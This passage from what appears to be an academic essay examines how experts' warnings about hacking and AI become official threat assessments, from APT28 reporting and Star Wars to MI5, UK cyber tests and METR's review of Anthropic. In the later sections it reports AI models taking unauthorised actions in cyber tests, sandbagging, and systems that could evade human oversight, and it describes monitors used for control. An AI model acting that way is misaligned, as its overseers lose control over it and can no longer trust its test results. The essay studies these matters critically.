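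Nobody knows what share of all attacks falls on civil society, so the 13 per cent figure does not by itself prove neglect. The reporting on APT28, a hacking group that the US government has linked to Russian military intelligence, is more convincing evidence. Of the companies' 57 reports on the group, 15 mentioned civil society. Yet when one company, SecureWorks, counted the targets of an APT28 campaign in 2016, civil society made up 36 per cent. In another case, a Trend Micro report listed a web domain with "tibetnews" in its name among the technical traces of an attack, but described the attackers as interested in government, healthcare, transport and high technology.

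Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot prove that commercial motives caused the omissions, and that independent centres are themselves biased towards civil society. Deibert, a co-author, directs the Citizen Lab, whose investigations supply much of the comparison. The study measured what companies published, not what they told clients or what intelligence agencies knew, so it is stronger evidence of a gap in the public record than of a gap in any government's knowledge.

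Even so, the finding matters to an official who tries to check one company's reports against another's. A rival's report may expose a firm that exaggerates a threat, but if every firm ignores victims who cannot pay, reading more reports will only make it seem that those victims are not being attacked. The paper suggests that this helps explain why Russian interference in the 2016 US election surprised so many policymakers, who had been preparing for espionage and attacks on infrastructure.

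### Scientists against "Star Wars"

Experts can also turn against an official programme. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to develop defences that would make Soviet nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Many scientists ridiculed the resulting Strategic Defense Initiative, popularly known as Star Wars, and some refused to take part. Rebecca Slayton's *Discursive Choices* examines this boycott.

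In *Arguments that Count*, Slayton compares how physicists and computer scientists argued about missile defence from 1949 to 2012. Physicists reduced the problem to simple systems that obey known laws. A physicist can calculate, for example, how much energy a laser needs to burn through a missile's casing at a given distance, and other physicists can check the result. Computer specialists had to argue about complicated systems full of mistakes. In *Disciplining Technopolitics*, Slayton finds that computer specialists persuaded people by appealing to common sense, whereas physicists could draw on the objectivity of their discipline.

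The computer specialists still had a strong case. According to R&D World's *Who Speaks for Science?*, which reports on one of Slayton's talks, nobody can test the software thoroughly enough to rid it of errors, because that would take a trial nuclear war. Much simpler defences have failed in use. During the 2003 Iraq war, software errors in the Patriot missile defence system led to two friendly-fire incidents.

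The government listened to physicists before computer experts because physicists already had a way to turn the problem into calculations. In the 1950s, scientists recognised that only high-speed computers could keep up with intercontinental missiles. But Slayton explains that the government's leading science advisers relied on physics because they had no method for analysing the risks of computers. She calls the codified knowledge and mathematical rules that a field brings to a new problem its disciplinary repertoire. Computing did not yet have a repertoire that could make software failure count as a serious objection. Even with the best scientific advice of the time, officials would have received competent answers about missiles but little about the programs meant to track them.

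Computer professionals spoke out against missile defence in the late 1960s and again, with better organisation, in the 1980s. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, trace the history of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which began in 1981 among computer scientists worried about nuclear war. Its early members read military planning documents and made technical criticisms of how the armed forces meant to use computers in battle. The Strategic Defense Initiative went ahead despite opposition, as a much-expanded research programme, but never became a working defence.

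### When officials defer and when experts dispute

A weapons programme can be compared only roughly with a hacking threat. The clearest difference is in who could examine the evidence. Critics of Star Wars could work from published physics and the Pentagon's own plans. Evidence of a break-in is held by the victim and the firm it hired, much as AI companies hold the results of tests on their own models, so an outside expert who doubts the firm's conclusion may have nothing to examine. Specialists did disagree in public about the attacks on Estonia, where Arbor Networks had its own measurements.

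Reagan had also promised a particular result, so critics could ask whether any system would achieve it. Critics have no similar way to test a warning that hackers might one day shut down the banks.

Money also affects what experts say, though less predictably. A university physicist could refuse missile defence funds and keep her post, but a security company that plays down a threat may lose sales. This gives the company a reason to stay silent, though it can also win attention by contradicting a rival or a government.

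Finally, officials came to the two subjects with different needs. Reagan had already chosen his goal and wanted scientists to achieve it, so those who thought it impossible had to take their case to the public. Officials facing an unexplained intrusion often do not know who is responsible or what the attacker wants. Haas thought this kind of uncertainty would make leaders seek expert advice. Officials are most likely to defer if the only people who can answer these questions also hold the evidence.

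## How AI researchers gained a voice on security

The US government had sought advice on computer security, but governments had not asked for the first famous warnings about AI, which came from people known for other work. AI researchers became the main public voices on the subject only around 2023, and many of them worked for the companies building the systems they warned about.

### Warnings from other fields, 2014 to 2018

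In 2014 the cosmologist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk said publicly that AI could threaten human survival. Bill Gates and the physicist Max Tegmark supported them. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, tracked press coverage of such statements from 2014 to 2018 and traced their effect on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States.

Galanos calls commentators such as Stephen Hawking "expanding experts", meaning people who use prestige earned in one field to become spokespeople in another. Sociologists of expertise had mostly studied how scientists deal with lay people, whereas Galanos studied experts who move into other fields. Hawking's undisputed standing as a physicist, for example, gave a minister no reason to think he understood AI.

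Galanos's doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), reports that proposals to regulate AI and robotics in 2016 often cited Hawking, who said that year that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity". The people who wrote the software had little part in the debate. Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists based in Britain, who said that hype could harm their research because the public might expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Many also admitted to exaggerating a little when they needed funding.

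AI experts were more involved than this account suggests. The chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) records that Hawking, Tegmark and a third physicist wrote their 2014 warning with Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley. Many recognised AI experts then signed an open letter calling for research on how to make AI robust and beneficial. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's witnesses for *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) included a professor representing an AI professional association. The committee also received written evidence from four organisations concerned with existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the 2014 best-seller *Superintelligence*, founded one of them and, according to Galanos, advised two others.

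The effect on governments had limits too. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks of AI were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* quotes the passage and objects that the Lords may have missed the existential risk. Citations of Hawking show that officials had heard the warning, but not that it changed their decisions.

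Galanos recommended that governments bring AI experts into policymaking. Governments were doing so within five years, although the experts with the best access to policymakers ran companies.

### The 2023 statement

AI researchers had reasons to avoid discussing human extinction. Those who worked on symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules, remembered the "AI winters", when disappointed funders withdrew their money, and often criticised talk of existential risk. Specialists in neural networks, which learn from examples, had avoided the label "AI", partly for fear of raising unrealistic hopes. They began using the label again once their methods succeeded. According to Galanos in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, a large part in this change was played by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who became a prominent commentator on existential risk.

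Hinton left Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI. He also signed a one-sentence statement that the non-profit Center for AI Safety published at the end of that month: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at the outset, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, described the statement as a "coming out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced such worries only in private. He compared them to the atomic scientists who warned the world about their own inventions.

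The Center for AI Safety divided the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". It listed Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as scientists. It listed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as a notable figure, along with a US congressman and Bill Gates. Gates had been one of Galanos's expanding experts, and he was now endorsing a claim that AI scientists were making themselves.

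Like the scientists at Toronto in 1988, the signatories made human life the referent object and compared the danger to nuclear war. But they did not say who should act or what they should do. An open letter earlier in 2023 had called for a six-month halt to work on models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, but none followed. Leaving out a remedy probably made it easier for company heads to sign.

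Politicians responded quickly. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, presented the statement as the united view of experts. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises this because AI researchers were deeply divided. Surveys have since measured that disagreement. Rishi Sunak also met AI company heads that May. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) records that the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI, so Sunak heard both the warning and a proposed response from the same people.

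### Scientists across borders

Company heads have an interest in how governments regulate their companies, and any national group of experts may look partisan to a rival state. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023, partly avoid both problems by bringing together senior scientists from China and the West. The conveners included Russell, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own.

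This is close to Haas's account of experts who influence several governments at once. If Chinese and American scientists warn of the same danger, a defence ministry will find it harder to dismiss the warning as a rival's trick. However, the participants cannot commit their governments to anything.

In May 2024, six months after the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park, 25 other leading AI scientists wrote in *Science* that world leaders were moving too slowly and not doing enough, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*.

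### The employees' letter of July 2026

Two years later, more than a thousand employees of companies that build the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. They warn of a real risk that capabilities will then advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They argue that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

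The letter is dated only July 2026, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives the day as 28 July. The number of signatories kept rising. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day has 1,134, 267 of them anonymous. The letter's heading then gave 1,171, and Willison reported 1,324 on 2 August. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, noted the next day that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter as companies.

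Unlike the 2023 statement, the letter has a definite audience and request, and it does not mention extinction. The request is mild, since the signatories want the option of slowing down but do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Some signatories went further in personal comments, and they differed on what needed protecting. Leo Gao of OpenAI treated humanity as the referent object. He compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. Christian Ryan of Anthropic thought American support essential for everyone's prosperity and for "the liberties of the free world", which makes his referent object partly a group of states.

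The AI companies also disagreed with one another, so an official who wanted to defer to them would first have had to choose between them. Four days earlier, Microsoft had organised a letter, signed by 235 companies, defending open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its signatories argued that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models is dangerous because each becomes a single point of failure. According to Willison, OpenAI later signed the letter too, whereas Anthropic refused and warned of misuse for cyberattacks and biological attacks.

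### A small community with shared beliefs

A much smaller group had been concerned about extinction since the early 2000s. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe how several overlapping communities merged into one. Its members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future; and the study of existential risk. Ahmed and colleagues also examine how the merged community maintains itself through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, safety research and prize competitions.

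The paper illustrates this with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums and decides to devote her career to AI risk. She takes a job at a company that builds language models and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. Eventually she notices that the people who shaped her decisions are also shaping how companies, universities, journalists and policymakers think about AI.

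This small group comes close to being an epistemic community in Haas's sense, though AI researchers as a whole do not. It has organised itself to advise officials, so those who look for "AI experts" may hear most from it and mistake its views for those of the field.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and warns of an intellectual monoculture. It proposes that researchers document and share their work so that outsiders can challenge it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that these researchers avoided academia's problems by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. If the peers who vouch for a researcher share the same forums and fears, their recognition gives officials less assurance than it seems to.

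Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out rival communities, such as AI ethics researchers who focus on present harms. Their study explains how the safety community's beliefs spread, but has little bearing on whether those beliefs are true.

### Donors, fellowships and the charge of capture

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that over about a decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The people they supported found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The most influential donors include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was briefly another large donor in 2022, until his exchange went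 bankrupt.

Some of this money paid for fellowships that place people in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit that Moskovitz's philanthropy has funded, trains people with technical knowledge and places them in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Other groups lobby legislators openly. More than 100 British parliamentarians support ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security.

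Critics call this capture but disagree about who has captured whom. Political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse "doomers" of obstructing American progress and promoting rules that favour Anthropic, in which Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who shares the movement's fears, worries that many of its members are too close to the companies to propose anything that would hurt them. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that superintelligence gets too much attention when existing models already urgently need governance.

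Defenders of the fellowships reply that government lacked people who understood AI and could not match company salaries. This is plausible, since the National Research Council made the same complaint about computer security in 1991. A fellow's funding does not prove that she gave bad advice, and the companies funding the attack on "doomers" have interests of their own. But while a shortage of staff explains why government accepted help, it does not explain why so much of that help came from donors with one view of which dangers matter most.

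### When the builders raise the alarm

Employees of AI companies know things that nobody else does, because they see how a model behaves in training and what it can do before the public hears of it. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, wrote a letter reported by The Hill. They said that, without effective government oversight, people like them were among the few who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking.

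The same people also have a stake in what governments believe. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science that the 2023 statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". On this view, a company that calls its product dangerous is also advertising how powerful it is, and distracting from harms such as biased algorithms and exploited workers. The charge applies more to chief executives than to the 13 employees, who were criticising their own industry and wanted contractual protection from retaliation. The July 2026 letter falls somewhere in between, because its signatories warned about their employers' work but two of the largest employers agreed with them.

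Knowing how a model works, like knowing how a power station's software works, does not include knowing how rival governments would behave. Hinton knows far more about neural networks than Hawking did, but he too becomes something of an expanding expert when he compares AI with nuclear war.

Unlike AI companies that warn about their own models, computer security specialists writing in *Computers at Risk* mostly criticised products that other people had made. Security firms later profited from alarm, but they sold protection against other people's attacks. A rival firm or an intelligence agency could sometimes observe the same hackers, whereas a company that has built an unreleased AI model controls who may examine it. The AI company's motives are also harder to judge, because a warning may attract investors or bring unwelcome regulation.

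AI companies could also reduce the danger by changing what they build, whereas no security firm could make hackers stop. Signatories of the 2026 letter attribute their failure to slow down to competition. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) analysed 31 texts by prominent technology commentators and found that these writers often treat AI as if it acted by itself, which hides the people who decide to develop it. This finding is a reason to examine explanations like the signatories' closely.

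The companies' conduct supports both readings. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models during cyber tests. According to Fortune (2026), both were also said to be working on more powerful models.

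## How governments turn technical judgement into official threat assessments

A letter signed by many AI researchers becomes a government's view of a threat only when officials adopt it. To do so, they need technical judgement in a form they can use and defend. To get it, governments have hired AI specialists, commissioned scientific reviews, paid contractors for studies and tested AI models themselves. Britain has done all four since 2023. Readers can use its public records to partly trace a warning about loss of control over AI from scientists to MI5, the domestic security service, and then to Parliament.

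### Hiring the specialists

When the British government set up its Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, it employed few people who understood the technology, the same problem the National Research Council had found in Washington in 1991. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce and recruited AI researchers. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which gave AI scientists a formal link to intelligence officials.

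At the Bletchley Park summit that November, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute is part of the science department, not an intelligence agency. A House of Lords Library briefing describes its work as testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour and developing ways to reduce the risk. One team designs procedures to stop AI systems from undermining human control, such as having an AI monitor flag suspicious behaviour for a person to examine. Another team funds research on training AI systems to behave as people intend, and looks for methods that would still work with little human supervision.

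Employing specialists lets a minister defer to people who work for her and have no model to sell, though she still cannot check their answers herself. Their knowledge is not wholly independent, however. The non-profit evaluator METR, which assesses AI companies' models, lists the institute among its partners and also gives technical help to the European AI Office. Two governments that compare assessments may therefore have consulted the same evaluator.

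### Scientific reviews and contracted studies

The governments that met at Bletchley Park signed a declaration that "substantial risks" might arise from unintended problems in controlling AI. One reason they gave was that nobody fully understood what the systems could do. Haas expected this kind of uncertainty to make leaders turn to experts. Thirty of the countries at the summit then commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Bengio led the writing. The first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

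Loss of control was on the diplomatic agenda before the scientific review began, so the review cannot have put it there. The review contributed a shared account of what experts believed and where they disagreed.

The 2025 edition distinguished passive from active loss of control. In the passive form, people stop supervising AI systems properly. The systems' decisions may be too fast or complicated to follow, staff may trust the systems too much, or competition may push an organisation to automate more than it can oversee. In the active form, an AI system undermines human control. Someone may have designed it to do so, or it may be misaligned, meaning its behaviour conflicts with what people intended.

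Bengio and his co-authors reported that experts agreed existing systems could not undermine human control, though some systems had "begun to display rudimentary versions" of the necessary abilities. Experts disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a serious risk. An official who cited the report to claim that science had settled the matter would have had to leave out this disagreement.

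A contracted study addresses a narrower question, which the customer chooses. The British government commissioned RAND Europe, part of the organisation that ran the 1996 cyberattack exercise, to study how to prepare for loss-of-control incidents. That question rested on the assumption that such incidents were likely enough to be worth preparing for. RAND's report of July 2025 is therefore poor evidence of how likely they are, although it is good evidence that officials took the danger seriously.

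RAND's first recommendation was that governments and AI developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. By the middle of 2025, Britain was therefore preparing for an emergency without agreed criteria for recognising one. RAND also advised developers to plan how they would raise the alarm and contain a system quickly, and asked governments to consider compulsory reporting and to protect whistleblowers. Companies would probably see an incident first, and victims of computer break-ins had often preferred not to disclose them.

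Compulsory reporting would need a law, and the UK government had published no AI safety bill by January 2026. In December 2025, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told MPs that she was considering specific areas where action might be necessary rather than "a big all-encompassing bill".

### From the scientists' report to the House of Lords

On 16 October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. He spoke mainly about terrorism and hostile states. The introduction to the speech, as reproduced in Hull & Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025), mentions near-record numbers of terrorism investigations but not AI. In one passage, however, he said MI5 also needed to examine the dangers that might one day come from "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios,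 but that it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm. According to The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI*, British spies had begun work on the problem.

McCallum cited no study in this passage. He named the AI Security Institute, alongside MI5 and GCHQ, as a body the public would expect to be thinking about the danger, but he did not present it as the source of his warning.

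MI5 almost certainly relied on somebody with technical knowledge. Its officers can learn of a bomb plot from an informer or an intercepted message, but neither method will reveal what a future AI system might do. The institute is the obvious candidate, since it works for the same government and tests for this behaviour. The International AI Safety Report, published nine months earlier, is another possible source. But MI5 may employ its own specialists, and newspapers had covered loss of control for years. No public document confirms that McCallum deferred to a particular group of scientists, so this remains an inference.

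The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December, found that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. The published report cannot have been McCallum's source, because it came out two months after his speech, although the institute's staff may have told MI5 about earlier results in private. There is also no reason to think that the speech prompted the research, since the institute had described its work on control in March, seven months before the speech.

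The day before the trends report came out, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in a written answer that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". This is close to pure deference, because his reason for paying attention was the experts' concern, and he did not say in that sentence who they were or what had convinced them.

The documents are clearest about the last step. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, put down a question for debate in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026. He asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable, "given the recent threat update warning" from Ken McCallum, the head of MI5. He cited McCallum, who had given the subject a few sentences, rather than the International AI Safety Report, which discusses it at length. In this question, McCallum's office gave the warning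 a weight that the scientists' evidence had not.

That is one peer's wording, and Parliament could have raised the subject without MI5. MPs had debated AI safety in December, and many parliamentarians already supported ControlAI's campaign. The speech gave Lord Fairfax a recent and respectable reason to ask.

The Library's researchers relied mainly on scientists to explain the danger to members before the debate. Of the 18 notes to their account of loss of control, ten cite the International AI Safety Report and one cites MI5. The public record therefore shows a peer relying on MI5, parliamentary researchers relying on scientists, and a minister relying on unnamed experts. It does not show how the scientists' judgements reached MI5, which would reveal most about how a security agency forms its view of AI.

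The warnings from the scientists, MI5, the institute and the Library overlap a good deal, though a member of the House of Lords who read them all might count four separate warnings. The institute provided the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, McCallum pointed to the institute, and the Library drew on all of them. McCallum and the Library both referred to systems that evade "human oversight and control". If the scientists were wrong, most of the other warnings could be wrong for the same reason.

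### How a test result becomes a security fact

Testing gives officials more direct evidence because it concerns what a particular model did. On 1 December 2026, the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

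The meaning of such a result depends on who chose the test. The institute built this one with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises on cyber defence, reviewed the design. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states that the test aimed to find out whether models can discover a way into a company network on their own when nobody has deliberately left one. A company that designs its own test can make it too easy or too hard, but here a government body and a security agency decided what counted as difficult. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote of the outcome, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

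The AI Security Institute needed OpenAI's cooperation to test GPT-6.2 Astra. It had the model for four days in November, before the public release, and ran it without the usual safeguards against cyber misuse. Ordinary customers cannot get a model in that state, and when the Library wrote its briefing in January, Britain had no AI-specific law that could have compelled a developer to hand over a model. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute says it expects to test other companies' frontier models in future. Until it does, officials cannot tell from this result whether OpenAI's rivals are ahead or behind.

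OpenAI had also set the threshold. The top level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, is "Critical". Mathrubhumi reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra this rating for cyber security on 3 September, almost three months before the institute published. According to OpenAI, the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems without step-by-step guidance. The company gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating at its launch in November. The institute then said its results supported both ratings.

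A government laboratory had used its own test to check OpenAI's claim, but on OpenAI's scale. The check is useful because it makes the company's rating harder to dismiss as advertising, as critics had dismissed AI companies' warnings in 2023. It does not show that "Critical" is the right threshold, or that governments should treat a model differently once it crosses that threshold. Ministers could reasonably prefer a lower one, and no cyber test could show whether they were right.

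After the result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences, turning a finding about models into official advice about a threat. A threat also depends on who uses a model, whether safeguards stop them, and how defenders respond. In the institute's test, the models ran without safeguards and faced no active defenders, and a mistake in the set-up gave them more access at the start than the designers had intended. The institute disclosed these conditions, but an official who repeats only the score leaves out much of the information needed to judge the threat.

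Loss of control is harder to test for than hacking. A model has either broken into a network or it has not, but RAND had found no shared criteria for recognising loss of control. The Library also mentions "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities by underperforming in a test. No test of a model can measure the passive form, because it depends on how much supervision an employer will pay for.

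### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evaluators need a company's internal records to answer some questions, such as whether AI is speeding up AI research, which the employees' letter of July 2026 warned about. Without them, an outside evaluator would have to guess how much computing power the company uses, how many researchers it employs and how much of their work AI now does.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would read the confidential material and report their conclusions.

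METR's work at Anthropic had begun before the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to roughly two and a half full-time posts and stayed from mid-August to late October. It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

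METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index of test scores, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to such tests than its rivals' are. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

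Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This may well be a good reason, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could worsen the problem METR was studying. But Anthropic, the subject of the assessment, also decided what the public could see of it.

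METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether any finding depended heavily on it. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where they have to take METR's word. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator with the same documents might have reached a different figure, but the public cannot find out.

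Even so, outside access showed that Anthropic's public wording, though defensible, gave readers a firmer impression than the company's own analysis supported. Its public risk report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR was able to read. There the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

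METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

An evaluator that needs a company's permission to work has a reason to be lenient. METR has also carried out assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and a company that disliked its findings could stop inviting it. METR's dealings with Anthropic are evidence against such leniency. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. The company had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the sample size and question framing made the results weak evidence about overall risk.

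### Auditors under the White House accord

The US government has asked for outside checks without prescribing how they should work. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

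*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

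Under this timetable a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor would check. The standards are also internal to each company. A financial auditor compares a firm's accounts with rules the firm did not write, and in 1991 the National Research Council wanted computer security to move towards a similar system. If each AI company writes its own rules, six favourable audits could each mean something different.

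Payment is another difference from METR's arrangement. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. A large firm with many clients could probably meet that condition while charging a fee, and Anthropic already counts the consultancy Accenture among its evaluators. A small specialist firm may know more about AI but would find it harder to lose a client of Anthropic's size.

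The accord brings company safety work closer to the security agencies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that met the companies to agree the deadlines, so any findings it receives will reach him. But the published commitments cover what companies must set up and do not give the task force a right to see an auditor's evidence. If the auditors accept redactions like those in METR's assessment, Clayton will have to negotiate separately for the evidence or rely on the auditors' conclusions.

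## How AI warnings change when security institutions adopt them

An official who accepts that an AI model is dangerous still has to decide whom it endangers and what to do about it. Suppose a defence ministry believes the British finding that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-protected company network. The ministry could press for limits on such models everywhere, since criminals in any country might misuse them. Or it could buy the model and try to stay ahead of its rivals. The test doesn't show which response is better, so the ministry can defer to the testers about the danger and ignore their views on the remedy.

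### Threats and risks

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined how Americans present AI as a security issue by analysing 25 texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press. They used the program Atlas.ti to label passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They took the first codes from securitisation theory and added others after a first round of reading. They counted how often each code appeared, identified which codes appeared together, and read the passages where the most significant pairs occurred.

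They sorted the texts using a framework from a 2024 article by Mark Rhinard and colleagues on how countries adapt to climate change. The framework distinguishes ordinary politics from two kinds of securitisation. Threat-based securitisation describes a direct danger to the survival of something valued, usually from an identifiable enemy, and justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy. Risk-based securitisation describes conditions that might lead to harm later, and justifies precautions such as safety margins. A ministry would be using threat-based language if it warned of Chinese AI weapons, and risk-based language if it warned that hospitals and banks were coming to rely on faulty models. Much risk-based securitisation would count only as politicisation by the Copenhagen School's original standard.

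Most of the technical texts treated humanity as the referent object. Statements from three meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned of catastrophic risks to humanity and called for international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class these statements as risk-based macrosecuritisation and the 2023 extinction statement as threat-based. Government texts mostly named the nation as the referent object, although two texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, treated AI as an ordinary political subject.

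The codes that appeared together fit this division. "Catastrophic" appeared with "control" 41 times and never with "militarisation", while "adversary" appeared with "militarisation" 18 times and with "regulation" once. People who feared a catastrophe seem to have wanted different things from government than people who feared an enemy.

Government bodies also differed from one another. The study compares President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI with a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. Militarisation made up 10.67 per cent of the codings in the commission's report and 1.60 per cent in the order. Regulation made up 3.34 per cent in the report and 20.32 per cent in the order. The commission's report also referred to China 696 times.

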